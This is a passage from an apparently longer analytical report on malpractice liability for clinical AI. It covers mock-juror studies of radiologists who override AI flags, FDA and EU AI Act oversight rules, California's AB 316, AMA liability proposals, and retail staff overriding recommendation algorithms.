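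| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 results, giving standard care raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor was following the software. Following the software raised it by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave. Participants gave nearly twice as much weight to whether she had taken the advice as to whether she had given standard care.

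According to the legal table, a doctor who rejected non-standard advice and gave the usual dose should be safe from liability, yet participants rated her below a doctor who gave five times the usual dose because the software recommended it. Tobia and his co-authors call the difference small, and among the Americans in the later study it could have been due to chance. But neither American sample gave the doctor any credit for choosing standard care when the software advised against it.

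Mock jurors in all four groups judged rejecting advice that agreed with standard care to be the worst choice. In the American samples, the penalty for rejecting that advice rather than accepting it fell from 1.9 points in the earlier study to 0.7 in the later one. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a replication. The pattern did replicate, but they don't address the smaller penalty. Americans may have become less impressed by AI in the three years between the studies. The two studies also worded the question differently, so the comparison is rough.

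The German physicians were more lenient than the public, and they thought it about equally reasonable to follow standard and non-standard advice. Only 248 physicians took part, all from four university hospitals, and they may not resemble the experts courts appoint.

### A missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied fictional cases in which a radiologist dismisses a correct AI flag. Their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, involved 1,334 adults in the United States. In one story, a patient arrives at hospital with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but makes bleeding worse, so they first order a CT scan to rule out bleeding. The radiologist misses a brain bleed, the patient gets the drug, and the bleed causes irreversible brain damage. In the other story, a radiologist misses a lung cancer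 on a CT scan and the patient dies.

The researchers randomly assigned 652 people to versions of the first story and 682 to versions of the second. Participants then answered one yes-or-no question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, the person suing. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the result for every version.

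| Version of the story | Sided with the plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors told that 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; jurors told that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row. The share of participants who found against her was 17 percentage points higher when the AI had caught the bleed than when the story had no AI. For the cancer, the increase was 13.5 points. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the share was not clearly higher or lower than with no AI.

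In the brain bleed story, telling jurors that half of the software's flags were wrong eliminated the penalty for overriding it. Telling them that its "clear" results were nearly always right helped a radiologist whom the software had agreed with, and only a third of those jurors sided with the plaintiff.

For lung cancer, the corresponding drops were about 6 and 7 points. With roughly 136 people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have reacted to how serious each illness and outcome seemed. A lawyer defending a doctor who missed a cancer can't rely on an error rate to persuade the jury.

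### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

Bernstein's team then tested whether it matters when the radiologist sees the AI's result. They gave 282 online participants the brain bleed story again. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the software had flagged it. In the other, she read it without the software and then read it again after seeing the flag. In both versions, she reported no bleed.

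According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the plaintiff after the single reading, and 74 of 140 (53%) did so after the double reading. The gap is about 22 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The 53% is close to the 56% who found against the radiologist in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved.

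AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. Deference doesn't fit the scenario, because the radiologist overrode the AI in both versions. More likely, jurors took the extra reading as a sign of care. They may also have reasoned that a bleed she missed twice must have been hard to see.

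German breast screening already uses this order for its safety net. It takes more time than reading once, which reduces the saving that leads many hospitals to buy the software. The experiment also doesn't cover a bleed that both the radiologist and the AI miss. In that case the radiologist would have read the scan twice and received no warning.

### Short stories and a filmed trial

Participants in these experiments read a brief story and answer alone, whereas real jurors listen to opposing experts, see the scan, hear the judge explain the law and have to reach a verdict together. More than half of Bernstein's participants found against the radiologist even when the story involved no AI, so the differences between versions of the story are more informative than the percentages. Participants also judged only whether the radiologist met the duty of care, not whether a failure to meet it caused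 the injury.

An older experiment more closely resembled a trial. In *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) filmed eight versions of a malpractice case about possible appendicitis. In some, the doctor used the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results. They sent the DVD to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service, according to their conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006).

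Jurors mostly judged doctors by whether their decisions fitted the symptoms. Using the aid did not affect the verdict. But when jurors found doctors liable, they punished those who had gone against the aid more harshly than those who had followed it.

Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, found something similar using written stories and 320 students, about half of them medical students. The students judged a doctor less at fault for an error made while following a computer's advice. They judged a doctor who erred after defying the advice about as much at fault as one who had no computer.

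In the older studies, following advice gave the doctor some protection, but overriding it didn't make an adverse verdict more likely. The extra blame in Bernstein's results may be new, because people expect more of AI than of a points score. It may also come from the format, since someone who has read a few paragraphs knows little except that the software was right and the doctor was wrong, while a juror who has watched a whole trial can weigh the symptoms. Running the filmed version with modern AI would help to settle this, but nobody appears to have done so.

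Few malpractice claims reach a jury. Tobia and his co-authors point out that most settle, and that lawyers on both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Jurors' attitudes can therefore affect what an insurer pays even when a case settles.

### Why an override attracts blame

Bernstein's explanation is that people overrate the software. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), he says they fall into the trap of thinking that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Someone who believes that would think a radiologist who disagrees with the AI's flag has rejected the correct answer.

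Hindsight probably adds to this. Jurors know from the start that the patient had a bleed, so they know the flag was correct, which the radiologist couldn't tell at the time. The patient is harmed in every version of these experiments, as in every real lawsuit, so the results can't show how much of the blame comes from knowing the outcome.

A flag also makes it easy to imagine the harm not happening, because the radiologist only had to agree with the AI instead of noticing a faint patch by herself. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the radiologist who read the scan twice ignored the same flag and drew much less blame. Jurors seem to care about how she dealt with the warning as well as whether she got one.

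*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that the public consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, though here jurors would assign the blame, with money at stake.

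It is less clear why error rates help. One of the two figures jurors heard makes the software look reliable when it clears a scan, which suggests that a bleed it missed was hard to see. The other makes its flags look unreliable, which gives the radiologist a reason to dismiss one. Both inferences are sound, but Bernstein's team suggests a simpler explanation, that any reminder of the AI's imperfection makes people more forgiving of a doctor's mistakes.

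A further version of the experiment could separate these explanations by telling jurors that only 5% of the flags were wrong. That figure should still help the radiologist if it merely reminds jurors that the AI is imperfect, but it should count against her if they reason well from it. An experiment with real jurors and an invented lawsuit against an auditor gives some support to the second explanation. The jurors blamed the auditor more for overriding a highly reliable decision aid than for not using one.

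### How much a flag should count

Suppose a hospital runs brain-bleed software on 1,000 head scans, and 100 of the patients have a bleed. This is a realistic share, since Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, report bleeds in 10.5% of 2,960 scans. Suppose also that the software catches 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of the other scans. It will flag 90 patients with a bleed and 90 without one:

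P(bleed if flagged) = 90 / (90 + 90) = 50%

Software that is correct on 90% of scans is therefore correct on only half of its flags. Only 10 of its 820 "clear" results, or 1.2%, are missed bleeds. Bernstein's participants heard almost exactly these two error rates. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* reports much the same pattern in a test of real software on 435 scans, where the software was correct on 90.2% of scans and 56.7% of its flags.

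The radiologist has also looked at the scan herself, and her opinion is evidence too. Say that she misses 10% of bleeds and correctly clears 98% of scans without one, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Among the 180 flagged scans, she will see no bleed in 9 of the patients who have one and in 88 of those who don't:

P(bleed if flagged, but she sees none) = 9 / (9 + 88) = about 9%

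The safety-net alerts in German breast screening happened to be right about as often. The true figure for brain bleeds could well be lower than in the example, because faint bleeds are hard for both the radiologist and the software to detect, so the software would flag fewer of the ones she misses.

A one in eleven chance is far too high to ignore before giving t-PA. She should look again at the marked area and, if she is still unsure, ask a colleague. But she shouldn't accept the flag automatically. Most of the other ten patients would gain nothing if she did, and any having a stroke from a clot could lose brain tissue while waiting for treatment.

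If this radiologist overrides eleven flags after a careful look, ten of her decisions will be right and nobody will sue over them, so a jury will see only the eleventh. The override is therefore poor evidence that she was careless, and what she did after the flag appeared is much better evidence. Even the 50% error rate that helped her in the experiment makes the flag look more reliable than it was, because it includes all the obvious bleeds that she would have agreed about. About 91% of the flags she disputes are wrong.

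Few hospitals are likely to have that second figure. To produce it, a hospital has to record what the radiologist thought before she saw the flag and then follow up the patients. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the experiments, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple facts such as false positive rates can strongly influence jurors. A radiologist whose hospital never measured these rates would have to rely on the developer's numbers, which may come from quite different patients.

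### Defensive follow-up tests

If overriding a flag is legally risky, a radiologist can protect herself by ordering another scan. Doctors call this defensive medicine, meaning tests or treatment they order mainly to avoid being sued. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about it because needless follow-ups cost money and make patients anxious. The American Medical Association is already asking legislators to shield doctors from liability for AI's mistakes.

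Radiologists have reason to fear lawsuits. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors featured in 71.3% of the radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and radiology payments since 2010 averaged about $344,000. *Radiologist burnout*, a review article, cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than half said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. It adds that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could later find a flag the radiologist dismissed.

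Radiologists also have a legal incentive to accept the AI's flags. Accepting a false flag sends a healthy patient for another scan, which is unpleasant but seldom leads to a lawsuit, while overriding a correct flag may put the radiologist in front of a jury.

None of this shows that radiologists are ordering more tests because of AI flags. The mock-juror studies measured what members of the public thought of a doctor and didn't test doctors' own decisions. The Swedish and German screening studies offer some evidence against such an effect, since radiologists in both dismissed many flags and AI added hardly any false alarms. But those radiologists don't face American juries, and they worked in organised programmes where they shared decisions in consensus meetings.

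Counting follow-up scans in American hospitals wouldn't settle the matter by itself. In the brain-bleed example, a second look at every disputed flag would be good medicine, even if the radiologist ordered it out of fear. A hospital could test this better by keeping flags in the permanent record for some randomly chosen scans, deleting them for others, and telling the radiologist which was which. If she ordered more follow-ups when the flag would stay on file, and the extra tests found very little, those tests would be defensive.

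## Rules and proposals for dividing medical liability

Juries judge individual cases after harm has happened, while legislators, regulators and professional bodies are trying to settle in advance who should be responsible for AI advice. They can use safety regulation, which controls what developers may sell and how hospitals must use it, and liability law, which determines who compensates injured patients. Both rely on doctors to catch mistakes, often without any check on whether doctors are able to do so.

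### The American exemption for advice a doctor can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support from its control. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
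2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

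The first condition keeps mammography software under FDA control, however carefully radiologists check it. The third excludes software that advises patients directly. The fourth depends on what the developer intends and displays, not on what doctors do. A developer can try to meet it by showing reasons and sources on the screen, and the statute doesn't require anyone to check whether doctors read them. In experiments, explanations haven't reliably helped doctors reject wrong advice.

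Language models make the fourth condition harder to apply. A model can write a fluent explanation for its advice that may not describe how it produced that advice. A doctor can still judge whether the explanation is medically sound, as clinicians in Nairobi could when AI Consult explained a red warning, but this checks the argument rather than the software.

In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. Under the old guidance, software generally had to offer a doctor several options, because a single answer was too much like an instruction. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still expects developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, how it works and how they tested it, and to point out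 missing or unusual patient data. The doctor's review matters more under the new guidance because a single answer is quicker to accept than a list, but the change doesn't make doctors more likely to do that review.

Any rule that depends on review is hard to apply to urgent decisions. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* presents a teaching case about VitalSign, a hospital program that looks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes it scans 60 factors in each patient's record, and it alerts the nurse if it predicts a risk of 25% or more. The nurse can't check all 60 factors while a patient deteriorates, but she can't assume the alert is right either. Even if the program were perfectly calibrated, three out of four alerts at the 25% threshold would be false. The FDA has treated such alarms as medical devices, partly because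 users have so little time to check them.

Exemption from FDA review doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits, and may deprive it of a defence. When the FDA has approved a device through its strictest process, federal law blocks many claims against the maker under state law. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) discusses *Dickson v. Dexcom*, in which a federal court accepted a similar defence for a glucose monitor that had gone through a less demanding process. A developer of exempt software can't point to FDA review, but it can argue that Congress expected the doctor to review the advice. HeartWise made a similar argument based on its licence in Alabama.

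The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach for generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk, Bettelheim reports. In an October statement, the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, asked for oversight based on risk. The two positions could lead to very different amounts of monitoring, although they sound similar.

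AdvaMed is right that a low-risk tool doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that looks for brain bleeds. But for riskier tools, monitoring would produce information that doctors and courts lack, such as how often a flag is right when the radiologist disagrees with it. It could also show when a threshold needs resetting, as researchers found with mammography software in Britain. Any new framework would leave out exempt software, because the FDA's authority over software extends only to devices.

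### Oversight duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software meets this definition.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires the design to enable people to remain aware of it.

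Article 26 requires a hospital, as the deployer, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

These two articles come much closer than the American exemption to requiring full human oversight. Under them, a hospital must give the person it puts in charge support as well as authority. But neither article sets a minimum time for checking an output. German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. A hospital could assign a well-trained radiologist with full authority to override the software, give her a queue that allows 16 seconds a scan,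 and argue that it had complied. A regulator could and should answer that "support" includes time.

Awareness of automation bias may not do much to prevent it either. Planted errors misled the physicians in Qazi's first trial despite their training. To take Article 14 seriously, a developer would test whether users catch the system's mistakes instead of adding a paragraph about bias to the manual.

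Hospitals don't have to meet these duties yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in medical devices. The date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, is now 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these requirements would not apply directly, so the rules may change again before they take effect.

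The AI Act is enforced through fines and orders, and doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence by people and companies using AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claims against doctors and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's own law, though claims against developers are about to become easier.

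### Software under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. But an update that substantially modifies a program makes it count as a new product. The models behind the German screening software changed three times during one study, and courts may have to decide which such changes are substantial.

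Under the directive, software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or runs online. This settles the question for Europe, while American courts still disagree on it. A developer that sells defective software must compensate the people it injures, even if the developer took reasonable care. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hospital can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. A clinic chain that built its own tool, as Penda did with a partner, might well count as a manufacturer too.

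A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Many claims about wrong advice will probably fail this test. One missed tumour shows only that the program is imperfect, which the developer will have said in its instructions. Screening in the Swedish trial missed about a fifth of the cancers even with AI, and nobody concluded that the software was defective. To prove a defect, the patient would need to show something more, perhaps that the program performed much worse than the developer stated, that it failed on a particular kind of scanner, or that its display hid an important warning.

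Finding this out is hard for someone who has never seen the software, so the directive makes proof easier in several ways:

- A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, such as test results.
- The court presumes a defect if the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
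- If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. From 2028, the second presumption could connect the directive to the AI Act. If a display made it practically impossible for a radiologist to see why or where the software had found something suspicious, a patient could argue that the developer had broken Article 14 of the Act, and that the court should therefore presume a defect. Courts haven't yet had a chance to rule on this argument.

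The directive also covers harm that is partly the fault of someone other than the developer. Suppose a defective display and a careless radiologist together delay a cancer diagnosis, and the patient's loss comes to €500,000. The patient can recover the full amount from the developer, which can then ask the hospital for a share under national law. Only the patient's own fault can reduce the award. The developer can't limit what it owes the patient by contract or disclaimer.

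The 1985 directive had the same rule on third parties, but it will matter more now that software is clearly covered. The rule makes it much harder for a developer to avoid liability by arguing that the doctor's mistake was a superseding cause. It has no effect when the software wasn't defective. If a program correctly flagged the tumour on a clear display, its developer owes the patient nothing, however badly the radiologist behaved.

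### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that such a defendant can't argue, in the statute's terms, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

In a California court, the developer of an AI model, or a hospital or doctor who used it, can't avoid liability by arguing that the model taught itself to ignore a certain kind of tumour. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the software didn't cause it, or that another person or company was at fault.

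AB 316 is a rough, partial legal answer to Matthias's responsibility gap. It stops a defendant from using the machine's independence as a defence. It doesn't establish who pays instead, and a patient who can't prove negligence or a defect may still lose to every defendant. The law will probably change little in most medical cases, because a radiologist who missed a tumour was never likely to argue that the computer acted alone. She would argue that she reasonably relied on it, which AB 316 still allows.

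### The AMA's framework and vendor contracts

American doctors have adopted AI faster than the law has changed. In an AMA survey, 81% said they used it professionally, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). That figure covers any professional use, and using AI to write up notes carries different risks from using it to diagnose. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, calls the overall position "an unstable situation" in Physicians Practice (2026). The article also warns that avoiding AI could become a liability as courts' expectations change.

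In October 2026, the AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability that gives doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI separate responsibilities for preventing harm. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the AMA's reasoning that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from AI harm on their own when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. The AMA's general principle is that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent or reduce harm.

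In November the AMA adopted a policy that says more about what this would mean. Bettelheim lists its main demands:

| Party | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Doctors | Legal protection when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended |
| Developers | Responsibility for those injuries, adequate liability insurance, and disclosure of the product's limits and performance |
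| Hospitals, insurers and other organisations | Responsibility for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product |

In one example from the AMA, a system makes a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may be unable to check what information the system used. If the hospital's record system failed to pass on the latest results, the hospital and its suppliers could have prevented the mistake far more easily than she could. The argument for moving liability away from her is also strong when her employer requires her to use the tool, because she can't avoid the risk by declining.

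The framework also opposes indemnity clauses in contracts between developers and their customers (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 60% responsible and the medical practice 40%. Without an indemnity, the developer pays $600,000 and the practice $400,000. If the practice had promised to cover all claims arising from clinical use of the software, it would also have to reimburse the developer's $600,000. Its malpractice insurer might refuse to pay that part, since many policies exclude liability that a doctor takes on by contract.

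A developer can also indemnify the practice, but small practices rarely have the bargaining power to get this. Physicians Practice (2026) describes broad vendor disclaimers as standard and says many practices sign without knowing what happens if an AI recommendation contributes to a clinical error. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that indemnity clauses now also have to address risks such as algorithmic bias and privacy breaches.

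In KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), a psychiatrist objects that such terms put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. The psychiatrist argues that "assume nothing, disclaim everything" was acceptable for scheduling software but not for software that writes a suicide risk assessment, and wants vendors to offer clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnities. Indemnities would help even doctors who are never sued, because a company that has to pay for its errors has a reason to count them.

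The patient isn't a party to any of these contracts. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, points out that the contracts don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that controlled the AI in practice. The firm also cites a discrimination case against Workday, a maker of hiring software. The court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable because its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. A hospital patient might try a similar argument, though hiring law and malpractice law differ greatly.

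### The shield and the injured patient

The AMA's proposed shield would protect doctors whenever an AI product was at fault, which goes further than its principle that responsibility belongs to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Sometimes that will be the doctor. A radiologist who has the scan, the training and enough time is better placed than the developer to see that a particular shadow is a tumour, and a family doctor may know that a patient never takes his pills.

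The scope of this protection depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions require doctors to review every recommendation independently, a doctor who accepted one after a quick glance might lose the protection for not using the product as intended. Developers write those instructions, so they could weaken the protection by demanding more checking than any busy clinic can manage. To prevent this, legislators would have to ask whether the intended use was realistic.

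The AMA has sought limits on doctors' liability for some time. In 2025 it told the White House that liability should be "appropriately apportioned", with limits on what doctors owe for AI errors. Curtis, a member of an AMA panel, sounded stricter, saying that doctors who use AI "should understand they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" (Medical Economics, *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*). Curtis also wanted laws requiring developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

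Hospitals generally agree with the AMA that developers should be responsible for monitoring their systems' performance. They say flaws are hard to identify because many systems are opaque. But a developer may not know how a hospital has connected its product, which patients it is used on, or how much time staff have to use it. Hospitals know all three, so they can't reasonably leave all the monitoring to developers.

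The argument is sharpest over AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control agents and be responsible for them. He says that in most states the health care provider is liable if something goes wrong (Tanner 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. His claim is premature, at least for diagnosis, because hardly any published rulings address the question.

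An injured patient has different interests from all of these groups. She needs someone who is legally responsible, can pay, and has the evidence that would prove her claim. Doctors usually have malpractice insurance, and patients' lawyers know how to sue them. If the shield removes the doctor as a defendant, the patient has to sue the developer, and American plaintiffs tend to lose software cases when they can't identify a specific design defect. Many developers are also young companies. Silverboard told Medical Economics (2026), in an interview about the risks for medical practices, that most investment in health care AI goes to startups, many with little operating history.

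A young company may be unable to pay an injured patient. The compulsory insurance the AMA demands would help her collect an award, but she would still have to win her case first. A fairer rule would protect the doctor only if the developer is insured and liable without proof of carelessness, with evidence rules like Europe's. Otherwise the law would create the same gap in responsibility that AB 316 tries to stop defendants from exploiting.

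### Tools that act without a doctor

Some developers have accepted liability voluntarily, mostly where no doctor reviews the result. The best-known example is the maker of LumineticsCore, software formerly called IDx-DR that the FDA authorised in 2018. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes without needing to know how to read the images, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

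Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its software's diagnosis and carries malpractice insurance. In the trial behind the FDA's decision, the software detected about 87% of the patients who had the disease it screens for, so accepting liability can't sensibly mean paying for every error. The promise matters most if the software performs worse than it did in testing. It wouldn't cover a clinic that received a correct referral and forgot to tell the patient.

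Utah is testing Doctronic's software, which renews prescriptions. When the pilot began, doctors reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act alone. The company has obtained malpractice insurance. Tanner reports that Utah is considering shared liability, and Brian Anderson thinks the insurance may be a sign that more technology companies will accept part of the risk. A renewal is easier to automate than a diagnosis because a doctor has already chosen the medicine. But the software has to detect any changes since then in the patient's kidney function or other medicines.

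A company that sells one of these products, which work alone, may accept more liability than a company whose decision-support software only advises. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by adding a doctor to the process, even if the doctor had no time to check anything. The doctor would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and the patient would be hardly any safer.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard give a better reason for keeping a doctor. In a 2026 commentary, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that deciding what to do next is different, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, so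 a doctor may be right to depart from the textbook answer. Someone has to be accountable for that choice, and they argue that an accountable person weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

This argument is convincing for a decision about whether a frail patient should have chemotherapy, but less so for reading a mammogram, where there either is a tumour or there isn't. Parsons and Rodman also say that a doctor really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. A radiologist with 16 seconds hardly meets that condition. It doesn't follow from their argument that the doctor must pay for a developer's mistake, since she can owe the patient an explanation, and answer to her professional body, without being the only source of compensation.

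### One missed tumour, accepted and overridden

The rules lead to different results depending on how the mistake happened. For example, the radiologist who missed a tumour on a mammogram may have accepted the software's rating of the scan as clear, or she may have overridden the software when it flagged the tumour.

| Rule or proposal | She accepted a wrong "clear" result | She overrode a correct flag |
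|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Doesn't apply, because the software analyses images | Doesn't apply |
| US malpractice law | She is liable if a competent radiologist would have found the tumour | The same test, with the flag as evidence against her |
| AB 316, in California | Neither she nor the developer can blame the AI's autonomy | Makes little difference |
| AI Act, from August 2028 | Regulators can ask whether the design and the hospital's staffing allowed real oversight | The same |
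| EU Product Liability Directive | The developer pays if a defect contributed, even if she was careless too | The developer probably owes nothing, unless a defective display contributed |
| AMA's proposed shield | Probably protects her if she used the software as intended | Probably doesn't protect her, because the software was right |

The last row shows a problem with the AMA's proposed liability shield. It would protect doctors who accept bad AI advice but not those who reject good advice, whom mock jurors already judge harshly. Radiologists who want to avoid lawsuits would have another reason to agree with the software.

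In the error formula example, the invented radiologist read 1,000 scans. She accepted 60 of the software's 100 wrong answers and overrode 45 of its 900 right ones, making 105 errors. If the shield made her more deferential, she might accept 80 wrong answers and override only 27 right ones, making 107 errors. Not every error would injure a patient, but the number that could lead to a successful claim against her would fall from at most 105 to at most 27. Any patient injured by one of the other 80 errors would have to claim against the developer, and in the United States would usually have to prove that the software was defective and not just wrong.

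## Retail staff who can overrule the algorithm

Like the radiologist, some retail employees can accept or override software's recommendations, in their case about products or prices. Their mistakes usually cost their employer money and don't injure anyone, so retailers can run experiments that hospitals could hardly allow, such as ignoring some overrides at random.

### The changing job of a Stitch Fix stylist

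Stitch Fix, an American company, sends its clients boxes of clothes. A client fills in a profile of her size and tastes and asks for a delivery. As Stitch Fix explains in an online tour of its algorithms, software removes the clothes she has already received or asked to avoid, then ranks the rest by how likely she is to love them, based partly on what similar clients liked. Another algorithm assigns her a stylist with compatible taste. The stylist picks from the ranked list and writes a note on how to wear the clothes. The client keeps what she likes and sends back the rest, and the software uses her comments to rank clothes for her and for other clients.

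At first, the stylist chose all five items in the box from the software's suggestions, according to Stitch Fix's *Despite machines taking over the world, humans still prove useful* (2016). The company employed stylists partly because they could use photos, videos and written requests, which Stitch Fix's *Machine and Expert-Human Resources* (2014) describes as information that only humans had access to. That advantage has shrunk because the company now has software, described in its tour, that scores written requests and finds clothes resembling pictures a client likes.

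Stylists also choose less than they used to. By 2022, according to INFORMS (2022), an association of operations researchers, clients could preview ten items and pick up to five themselves, and a stylist filled only the remaining places. Stitch Fix had also opened a shop called Freestyle, which shows the algorithm's recommendations directly to clients. According to Gardiol's *Experts in-the-Loop at Stitch Fix* (2022), each day stylists there check a random sample of the outfits the software has shown to clients. They also put together their own outfits, which the company uses to train the software. In a test, this training raised the company's internal quality score by 14%.

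In June 2026 Stitch Fix still described its service as pairing expert stylists with AI. *Stitch Fix expands AI image generation to improve personalization* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that clients can now also create pictures of themselves wearing the recommended outfits. These pictures give clients another way to judge a suggestion without a stylist.

A stylist who reviews outfits after they ship can improve later ones, but she can't stop a bad one from reaching a client. Such a review would be a poor safeguard for mammograms, but it is good enough for clothes because clients can return what doesn't suit them.

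### Merchants who kept what the tool had flagged

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested whether employees' overrides improve on an algorithm by comparing results with and without them at an American car-parts retailer. The company had built a tool that used local car registrations, weather and sales history to flag underperforming products for removal from each store. Its purchasing staff overrode the tool more than half the time and kept the flagged products.

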